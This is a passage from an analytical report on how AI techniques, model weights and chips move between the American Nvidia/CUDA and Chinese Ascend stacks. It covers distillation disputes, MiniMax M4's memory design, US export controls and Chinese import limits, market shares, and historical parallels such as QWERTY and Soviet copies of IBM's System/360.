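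The low figure comes from two sources of waste. The data for one token is 1,152 bytes, but the chip fetches memory in 512-byte pieces. It therefore has to fetch three pieces (1,536 bytes) and uses only 75% of them. A core can also fetch about 50 pieces at once, but a scattered read requests only three, or 6% of that. Multiplying 75% by 6% gives 4.5%. Training adds another problem, because several cores may need to update the same token's gradient at once and have to take turns.

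Meituan's version therefore always includes the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens, which form unbroken runs. This version matched full attention in Meituan's tests. Meituan had to do research as well as programming, because it needed to show that the altered design still produced a good model.

### Papers and researchers

Published papers carry techniques in both directions. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that Meta's researchers built on DeepSeek's GRPO for their Code World Model. It also quotes Jerry Tworek, then a research lead at DeepSeek's competitor OpenAI, as saying that GRPO had greatly accelerated reinforcement learning at most American laboratories.

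In the other direction, Meituan adopted StreamingLLM's idea of always keeping the first and latest tokens. Researchers at MIT, Meta and other American institutions developed that method. M4, a December 2026 model from the Shanghai company MiniMax that runs on Huawei's chips, uses multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer published at Google in 2019. Both ideas were first developed on American hardware and also work on Chinese accelerators.

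Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Wu Yonghui, a longtime Google researcher, took charge of basic research at ByteDance's Seed division in early 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent later that year. Many researchers at American laboratories earned their first degrees in China. Nobody has measured how many techniques spread through job changes. A researcher's judgement about data or rewards is useful on any stack, but a CUDA specialist who moves to a laboratory with Ascend chips has to learn new tools.

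### Chinese weights in American products

Open weights, the published parameters of a trained model, save the recipient more than a paper does because the developer has already paid for pre-training. According to Hugging Face, turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost less than $300,000, about a twentieth of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3. A company that downloads a base model can start at this cheaper stage.

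American companies do this with Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their committees had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool.

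IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes what the companies told investigators. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. Its use of that model became public only after an independent developer recognized it.

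Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't capture this kind of use. Downloads give a better indication, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of those from the leading open-model repository over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). People download models for experiments as well as products, so the Chinese share of actual use could be higher or lower.

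The chairmen warn that Chinese models could become as hard to remove as Huawei's network equipment. DoorDash's answers support this only in part. The company estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reported that none of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment. Chinese industry experts called the committees' summer request to DoorDash politically driven, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026).

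These cases are weaker evidence about moving between stacks than they seem. Moonshot AI appears to keep its Nvidia chips for its most important training runs, and American servers also mostly use Nvidia chips, so the weights behind Composer 2 may have moved from China to the United States without changing stacks. LongCat-2.0 is better evidence, since Meituan trained it on Chinese chips and also supports it on GPUs. DeepSeek-V4 shows that weights can be moved to Ascend, although this took months of preparation.

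American model weights also reach China. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama models that it had trained further on R1's answers. Engineers who have a model's weights need to port only the inference code for its architecture, and they can check their work by comparing the ported model's answers with the original's.

### Distillation and the Chinese reply

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The answers are text, so they work equally well for training on Nvidia or Ascend chips. The developer can also get some of the benefits of a secret training method this way without learning the method itself.

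American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. The most detailed accusation is in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that Moonshot AI used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

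The day after the advisory came out, the Chinese Foreign Ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Its spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to technological self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry also called the allegations groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral and common technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies behind the advisory accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to companies getting around access restrictions and breaking the American developers' terms of use, and the Commerce Ministry's point that distillation is common doesn't address that objection.

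The advisory carelessly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but their dates still wouldn't fit. The error doesn't disprove the broader allegation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

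The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. That overstates its role in pre-training, where even 10 billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 35 trillion that Meituan used for LongCat-2.0. But billions of tokens could make a large difference in post-training, where data sets are much smaller and examples of good reasoning are scarce.

Chinese laboratories also buy training data openly. The House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from them, though Bot Mutiny notes that the committees did not confirm the figure. A laboratory needs no new kernels to use training examples, whether it buys or distils them.

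### The hardware lottery

Techniques might become harder to exchange if researchers in each bloc began to prefer ideas that suit their own chips. In her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary mathematics by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time were slow at doing many simple calculations in parallel. Neural networks succeeded only after researchers began to run them on GPUs, which companies had designed for video games. Hooker also discusses capsule networks, a design for recognizing images whose unusual operations ran poorly on chips built for matrix multiplication. Few researchers pursue an idea when every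 experiment is slow, so few people write the software that would make it faster. She expected more specialized chips to make unpopular ideas even more expensive to try.

If she is right, different techniques could succeed on each stack because they suit its hardware and software. There are some signs of this in China. Meituan and China Telecom adjusted their models to Ascend, and AI Proem expects each new Chinese model to suit Huawei's chips better than the last. An American laboratory might then port a Chinese technique correctly and still gain little.

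For now, though, mostly the same ideas run well on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Both devote most of their arithmetic capacity to matrix multiplication, and on both, moving data takes more time and energy than calculating. An idea like capsule networks would run poorly on either. The stacks differ more in degree, for example in how much memory a chip has and how well it handles scattered reads.

Laboratories can also change their earlier design choices. MiniMax's 2025 model, M1, relied on linear attention, which replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary. About eighteen months later, M4 used sparse attention in every layer.

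### MiniMax M4

MiniMax released M4 on December 3, 2026. The model has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token, and accepts up to a million tokens of text. The company's founder, Yan Junjie, rated it 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint, according to Chi and Xu.

Memory was a particular problem, because the KV cache (the keys and values of earlier tokens) normally stays in the accelerator's own memory. M4 stores one vector of 256 numbers per token in each of its 68 layers, a quarter as much as MiniMax's previous design. At one byte per number, a million tokens take up

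256 × 68 × 1,000,000 bytes ≈ 17.4 GB

Eight conversations of that length would nearly fill the 144 gigabytes of memory on an Ascend 950DT before the chip stored any of the model's parameters.

M4 therefore keeps most of the cache on solid-state drives, which are much slower than chip memory but far cheaper and easier to get. PyTorchKR's *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026) explains how this works. For each layer, an indexer picks 128 blocks of 16 tokens, or 2,048 tokens, which is about 0.2% of a million-token text. Each block takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 bytes, exactly one page on the drive, so the chip never reads a page for only part of its contents. M4 also picks the blocks two layers ahead, so the drive can deliver them while the chip works on the layers in between.

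The drives are too slow to supply every block. Doing so for a single user at 100 tokens per second would require about 3.6 gigabytes per second (2,048 × 256 × 68 × 100 bytes). The software therefore keeps frequently used blocks in chip memory and fetches only the missing ones from the drives.

MiniMax reports that at 100 tokens per second per user, its M4 model on Huawei's 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has half the GB300's memory capacity and 13% of its computing power. The result is impressive for the system as a whole, but MiniMax changed both the model and the chip, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Above about 130 tokens per second per user, M4 on the 950DT falls behind two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on the GB300.

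MiniMax also says the new attention has 4.48 times the throughput when reading a prompt and 8 times when writing an answer. PyTorchKR points out that these figures cover only the attention kernel and leave out the work of choosing the blocks, so the whole model gains less. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements until MiniMax publishes the weights, and it has promised to do so but hasn't given a date.

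M4's design works well with scarce memory, but the model hasn't closed the gap with the best American models. In MiniMax's own comparison, M4 was the best open-weight model on 27 of 30 tests, but it scored 44.0 on the programming test SWE-Marathon, compared with 73.3 for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Whether such designs help on Nvidia chips

GPU engineers have had much the same idea. *XM-Sparse* (2026) describes three systems, SparseServe, HiSparse and ECHO, that move the full cache from the GPU to the host computer's memory. They keep only the index and the most-used entries on the GPU, which leaves room to serve more requests at once.

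Keeping a reserve of recently used entries helps because sparse attention often selects the same tokens several times in a row. *AVSG* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Huawei with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Reusing entries already on the chip cut the time per output token by 39% compared with fetching the selected entries again, and throughput rose by a factor of 1.27.

An American laboratory could also adopt M4's kind of attention without training a model from scratch. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), which describes the forerunner of M4's method, reports that the earlier method can convert an existing model with almost no loss of quality. The laboratory would need new kernels for its chips, and for M4's full design it would also need software that lets those chips request data from the drives. It would probably gain less than MiniMax did, because a GB300 has twice the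 memory of a 950DT and runs short of memory less often.

M4 is therefore better evidence of adaptation to scarce hardware than of a shift towards a Chinese stack. MiniMax designed it to run on several families of chips, including the Zhenwu M890 from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on Nvidia GPUs, had used latent attention to save the same kind of memory. A Chinese laboratory with too few Nvidia chips would have had similar reasons to build M4.

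### What American laboratories don't publish

Researchers can port only what they know about. Hugging Face notes that the architectures of the best proprietary models aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether American designs have begun to favour Nvidia's strengths. The leading American laboratories also don't publish most of their training data and reinforcement-learning recipes.

Reasoning models give a rough idea of how long secrecy can delay a competitor. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its own method. DeepSeek may have started before it saw o1. It worked on Nvidia chips, so porting did not contribute to the delay. Four months falls within the estimates for porting a difficult model to Ascend, which range from a few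 weeks to more than half a year.

A laboratory that uses Ascend chips may face both delays in turn, because it has to work out an architecture before it can write kernels for it. Secrecy is almost certainly a larger barrier than the stack for data and reinforcement-learning recipes, which need little porting. The stack matters more for a published architecture or kernel. Because the best American laboratories publish so little about their newest models, secrecy probably now keeps more of their techniques from Chinese competitors than the stack does. But secrecy is less reliable, because a single departing researcher or correct guess can reveal a technique.

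American laboratories have faced much less secrecy when they borrow from China, because many leading Chinese developers publish both their methods and their weights. But Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If it did, companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded, but they might not get the next version.

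## Export controls and how far the two stacks have separated

Delays in porting software affect a Chinese laboratory only when it uses Chinese chips. Many Chinese laboratories still do much of their work on Nvidia chips, with the same CUDA software as their American competitors. How quickly that changes depends largely on US restrictions on Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies and on the Chinese government's restrictions on what those companies can buy.

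### American controls from October 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the fastest AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. A second round of rules, which took effect on November 17, 2023, covered the H800, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20. For the first two and a half years, the controls left Chinese developers with slower chips but hardly changed their software, because all these chips run CUDA.

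Since the 2023 rules, exporters have also needed a licence to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Country Group D:5 is the regulations' name for the embargoed countries. BIS extended the equipment controls to 21 more of these countries at the same time, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

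Later rules dealt with chip production. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended controls to more equipment made outside the United States with American technology, and restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, should check their customers. Such checks had already failed at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which made more than two million Ascend 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls began, according to an estimate cited by Blablová and Rahman.

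The Biden administration's last major rule would have gone much further. It would also have covered the weights of some closed models, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Policy on Nvidia's weaker chips changed several times. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, which froze Chinese orders, and in July Nvidia said it would get the licences. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a faster relative of the H100. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licence applications for these chips but now considers each one separately, according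 to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

The exporter has to certify that American customers have enough H200 chips, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments to China can't exceed half the number shipped to US users. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the US government charges a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies on these terms.

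### The rule of November 19, 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were barred from buying. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. This allowed Chinese companies to run their work on Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia.

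BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. If a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS decides each case on its merits. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies.

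Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillion operations per second × bits per number

For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators have to count sites that share work over a network as one, so they can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster among connected buildings.

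DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which used 2.66 million chip-hours, would have taken 146 days on 760 H800s instead of less than two months. LongCat-2.0's 10²⁵ operations would take more than a year on the same chips at 40% model FLOPs utilisation. Without a licence, a Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments and fine-tuning, but not for a competitive pre-training run.

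The second part of the rule covers five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS sees an unusually high risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. They don't need one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States, but this exemption depends on monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

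The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip. It formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including that rule's control on model weights.

BIS released the text on November 16, and it took effect on publication three days later. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The public can comment until January 19, so BIS may still change the details.

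*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. A company that lost 30% of its computing power and found no replacement would take 43% longer to do the same work (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). The effect on growth in computing power could be larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the rented total to rise from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The extra 1.8 million would have provided more computing power than all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, even if every one were a 910C.

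The rule also affects software. A laboratory that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia can use CUDA kernels as soon as someone publishes them. If it moves that work to Ascend chips at home, it has to port its code, even if it can get the same amount of computing power.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases

Chinese companies need their own government's approval to import Nvidia chips, even when American rules allow the export, according to 劉's *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (2026). In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing had not approved large imports, though several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips in the preceding months.

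Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. Even if all of them were 910Cs, which peak at about 750 trillion operations per second each, the H200s in Hong Kong would provide almost 40% more combined arithmetic speed. The H200s would also run existing CUDA code without porting.

Beijing still lets its companies buy some Nvidia chips. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for inference. This division makes sense if the aim is to build up a domestic stack with the least disruption, since inference is easier to port than training.

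Those companies would clearly buy more Nvidia chips if they could. In late October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, roughly triple the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, did not give a reason or rule out resuming shipments.

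### Chips sold, chips in use and chips for training

Sales figures make the separation look well advanced. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives shares for the first half of 2026 from the market research firm IDC:

| Maker | Share of AI accelerators shipped in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
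| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| Others | 19% |

The five Chinese companies in the table together had 47% of the market. The "others" include smaller Chinese makers and possibly foreign ones, so the total domestic share was between 47% and 66%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts it above half. Wang of Hutong Research estimates Nvidia's 2025 share at 55%, which leaves at most 45% for Chinese chips.

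Part of the change comes from Nvidia selling less. It shipped 678,000 chips in the half-year, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei had shipped a little over 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so it added at most 270,000, which made up for no more than about half of the drop in Nvidia's shipments.

These market shares alone can't show whether Huawei or Nvidia supplied more computing power, because IDC counted slow and fast chips equally and doesn't say which Nvidia products it included. An H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H200 about 989 trillion. If all of Nvidia's chips were H20s, Huawei would have supplied at least twice as much computing power as Nvidia with 910Bs, and about four times as much with 910Cs. If they were all H200s, Nvidia would have supplied at least one and a half times as much as Huawei.

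Annual chip sales do not measure which chips Chinese companies use, because these companies still have Nvidia chips from earlier years and rent more abroad. If rented Nvidia chips provided 30% of their computing power and Chinese chips provided half of the rest, Chinese chips would account for only 35% of the total.

Inference is moving to domestic chips faster than training. DeepSeek serves many users of V4.1 Flash on Ascend, and Beijing's purchasing policy pushes other companies toward domestic chips. Nobody has published the share of Chinese inference that runs on these chips. It could fall again, because the Nvidia RTX Pro cards on order suit inference better than large training runs, and there are more than four times as many of them as all the AI accelerators Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026.

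In training, the two blocs have separated much less. Blablová and Rahman studied 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024. Their count weights small experiments and flagship models equally, and it ends before Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE and Meituan's LongCat-2.0. But in July 2026, Li still described Nvidia as dominant in frontier training.

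Training matters most for catching up, because laboratories try new techniques there first. A researcher at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI who reads an American paper can probably still test the idea on an Nvidia chip. The company may later have to port it to Ascend to serve users, but it can find out whether the idea works before doing so.

### Several stacks inside China

The Chinese chipmakers in IDC's figures have separate software and disagree about what kind of chip to build. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a choice between GPUs, which can do many kinds of work, and chips specialized for AI, which many of the large technology companies prefer.

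The design of a Chinese AI chip affects how easily programmers can adapt code written for other chips to run on it. Huawei and Cambricon make specialized chips, and programmers write kernels for them in each company's own language. Moore Threads makes GPUs and a platform called MUSA that imitates CUDA. Hygon's accelerators use software derived from AMD's ROCm, which resembles CUDA. A laboratory with Moore Threads or Hygon chips may therefore find it easier to adapt a kernel from an American laboratory than one that DeepSeek wrote for Huawei's Ascend chips.

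A technique ported to Huawei's Ascend chips can run on most new domestic chips, because Huawei has about 60% of the combined sales of the five Chinese companies in IDC's table. The same work reaches far fewer chips when the port is for another maker. Hygon's 3% market share corresponds to about 60,000 chips in half a year, so a port to its chips reaches roughly a tenth as many new chips as a port to Ascend.

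Shared software such as FlagOS can reduce the duplication, and so could consolidation among the smaller chipmakers, but neither seems close. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows shipped more chips than a year earlier, and companies that can't get enough accelerators have a reason to buy from small makers, despite the extra work of porting software.

### Ascend chips outside China

If Huawei sold Ascend chips widely abroad, developers in other countries would also write and test code for CANN, and the Chinese bloc would grow. So far there is little sign of this. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

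Blablová and Rahman explain that American controls effectively blacklist the use of Chinese AI chips anywhere in the world, so a foreign company that installs them could face sanctions. A bank or telecoms operator that depends on American software or dollar payments would be taking a serious risk to save money on chips.

Huawei also has few Ascend chips to spare, and exporting them leaves fewer for Chinese laboratories. Kok and colleagues cite Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, who reports that China's top chip foundry, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

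The November 2026 rule could increase foreign interest in Huawei's Ascend machines. A data-centre company in Jakarta or São Paulo now needs an American licence for advanced Nvidia chips, and if BIS is slow or refuses, Ascend may be the best alternative. For the next year or two, though, Huawei probably couldn't fill many such orders without neglecting its customers at home.

### Whether the controls help or hurt

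Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known critic of the controls, argues that they force American companies to hand a Chinese market worth $50 billion to Huawei, according to 凤凰网. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. A developer who can't buy Nvidia chips buys Ascend, finds faults in CANN and writes kernels that it lacks. That work makes Ascend easier for the next developer to use, and if enough developers do this, Huawei ends up with software that people would choose even if they could buy Nvidia's chips.

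Much of what has happened since 2022 fits this account. Huawei's shipments rose by at least 40% in a year. DeepSeek, which trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, delayed V4 to get it working on Huawei's Ascend chips, then published libraries that other labs can use. Kok and colleagues write that the latest rule is likely to make companies prioritize domestic chips, which they once treated as a backup.

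Supporters of the controls reply that China would have built its own stack anyway. The Chinese government named hardware as a weak point in its 2017 AI development plan, and Huawei released its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019, before the controls of October 2022. American policy partly shaped Huawei's motives, since the United States put the company on a trade blacklist in May 2019, but the first Ascend chip was already out by then.

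The H200s in Hong Kong are better evidence that looser American rules would not have restored Nvidia's old position in 2026. The United States was willing to let Nvidia sell this powerful chip, and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing withheld approval for large imports.

That doesn't show what Beijing would have done without the earlier controls. By 2026 it had seen Washington ban the H100, then the H800, then freeze H20 sales and allow them again three months later, so it had good reason to distrust an offer of H200s. Before Beijing intervened, Chinese companies mostly stayed with Nvidia when they could. In 2024, two years into the controls, Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Huang is probably right that Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't have let them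 do so indefinitely, as his opponents argue.

The evidence that scarcity slows Chinese developers is more direct. Prices for H200 servers tripled in a year, and even a leading laboratory has to wait more than a year for new Chinese chips. Tencent has told investors that its next models may take longer. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

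Restrictions on equipment account for much of the limit on Huawei's supply. Without them, Huawei could meet the extra demand created by the chip controls by making more chips. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In 2025 fewer than half of its AI chips reportedly worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC. Huawei's past growth also overstates what Chinese factories can produce, because TSMC made many of its dies. The chip controls therefore increase demand for Huawei's chips faster than Huawei can increase supply under the equipment controls.

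The record supports the controls' defenders on hardware and Huang on software. Because of the controls, Chinese laboratories have less computing power, and CANN has more users and better kernels. Laboratories lose computing power as soon as shipments stop, whereas a software platform takes years to mature, and its improvements remain if Washington later lifts the controls. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive therefore has more reason to favour strict controls than someone who worries about which stack the world will use in 2035. No study can determine the exact balance, because researchers cannot observe what would have happened if China had been able to buy freely.

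Selling China weaker chips is a possible compromise because it keeps developers on CUDA while limiting their computing power. The H20 did this until 2025, and the RTX Pro 5500 could do the same for inference if Beijing lets in the three million cards that companies have ordered. It would be less effective for training, because the slow connections between cards would delay large runs, and laboratories that want more speed than Washington allows would still have to learn to use Ascend.

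## Earlier splits in technical standards and what followed

A laboratory that has moved its code to Ascend may not return to Nvidia when it can, because moving back also costs money. Economists have studied such choices since the 1980s, mostly in older technologies such as typewriters and power grids. Computers and mobile phones are closer parallels, and include several cases where a country or company left the dominant standard or tried to copy it.

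### Switching costs, network effects and converters

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses its history to explain how an early accident can settle a standard. The keyboard's inventor and Remington had nearly finished the layout by 1873, after rearranging the letters to keep the typebars from jamming. In 1880, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon avoided the jams altogether, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

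David's explanation begins with touch typing, which typists learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboards from the late 1880s. Offices that bought QWERTY machines could choose from more typists, and typists who learned QWERTY could work in more offices. Economists call this a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use compatible products. Switching costs also favored QWERTY. Changing a machine's layout became cheaper for manufacturers, while retraining the growing number of typists became more expensive, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

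David illustrates the role of chance with an urn that holds one red and one blue ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds. In this simple version the shares can settle anywhere, but if the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough, one colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn, and nobody can tell at the start which one it will be.

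*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) replied that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival, Dvorak. David had cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak made up for the retraining within ten days. But *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) reports that studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite elsewhere put Dvorak's advantage at only 2.3% to 6.2%. Many typists would be right not to switch for so small a gain. The reply weakens David's example of a bad standard that survived, but his account of network effects doesn't depend on that example. Likewise, a Chinese laboratory may stay with CUDA because it is locked in or simply because it prefers the better product.

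The condition for switching, which *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives in words, fits on two lines:

V = g₁/(1 + r) + g₂/(1 + r)² + …

switch if V > C

Here g is the gain in each year, r is the discount rate and C is the one-time cost of switching. Suppose switching costs a company $5 million and then gains it $2 million a year, and the discount rate is 10%. The gains have a present value of $4.97 million over three years and $6.34 million over four, so the company should switch only if it expects at least four years of gains. Network effects keep g small while few others use the new standard.

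Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that early adopters suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, so users may stay with an old standard even when they would all gain from moving together. A market may also switch too readily, because users who move ignore the harm to those they leave behind. A government can overcome users' reluctance to move first by making many of them move at once, as Beijing does when it limits imports of Nvidia chips.

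A converter lowers C by letting people keep what they already have. David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, studied the rotary converter, which linked alternating-current and direct-current electricity systems in the United States between 1890 and 1910. A power company could generate alternating current, which was cheaper to send over long distances, and still supply customers whose motors needed direct current. David and Bunn argue that the converter helped alternating current replace direct current. A CUDA-like interface on another company's chip is a modern converter and could similarly help new hardware replace Nvidia's.

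### Soviet copies of IBM's System/360

The Soviet Union tried to catch up in computing by copying the architecture of the leader, IBM. In the 1960s it had many kinds of computer and very little software that ran on more than one of them. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) describes how users wrote most programs in machine language and often modified their own machines, so even two installations with the same model might not be able to share code. Meanwhile, IBM had introduced System/360, a family of small and large computers that could all run the same programs, and built more than 35,000 by 1970. The Soviet Union had attempted such a family of its own, the Ural series, but probably never built 1,000 of them.

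According to *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025), a study of declassified archives, the Soviet leadership accepted in 1967 that its earlier measures had failed and that the gap was still growing. It chose to copy IBM's System/360 over other proposals from leading scientists. East Germany, which was already copying IBM, argued for the same choice. The main benefit of copying was access to software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years. By 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined the project, known as ES (for "Unified System") or Ryad.

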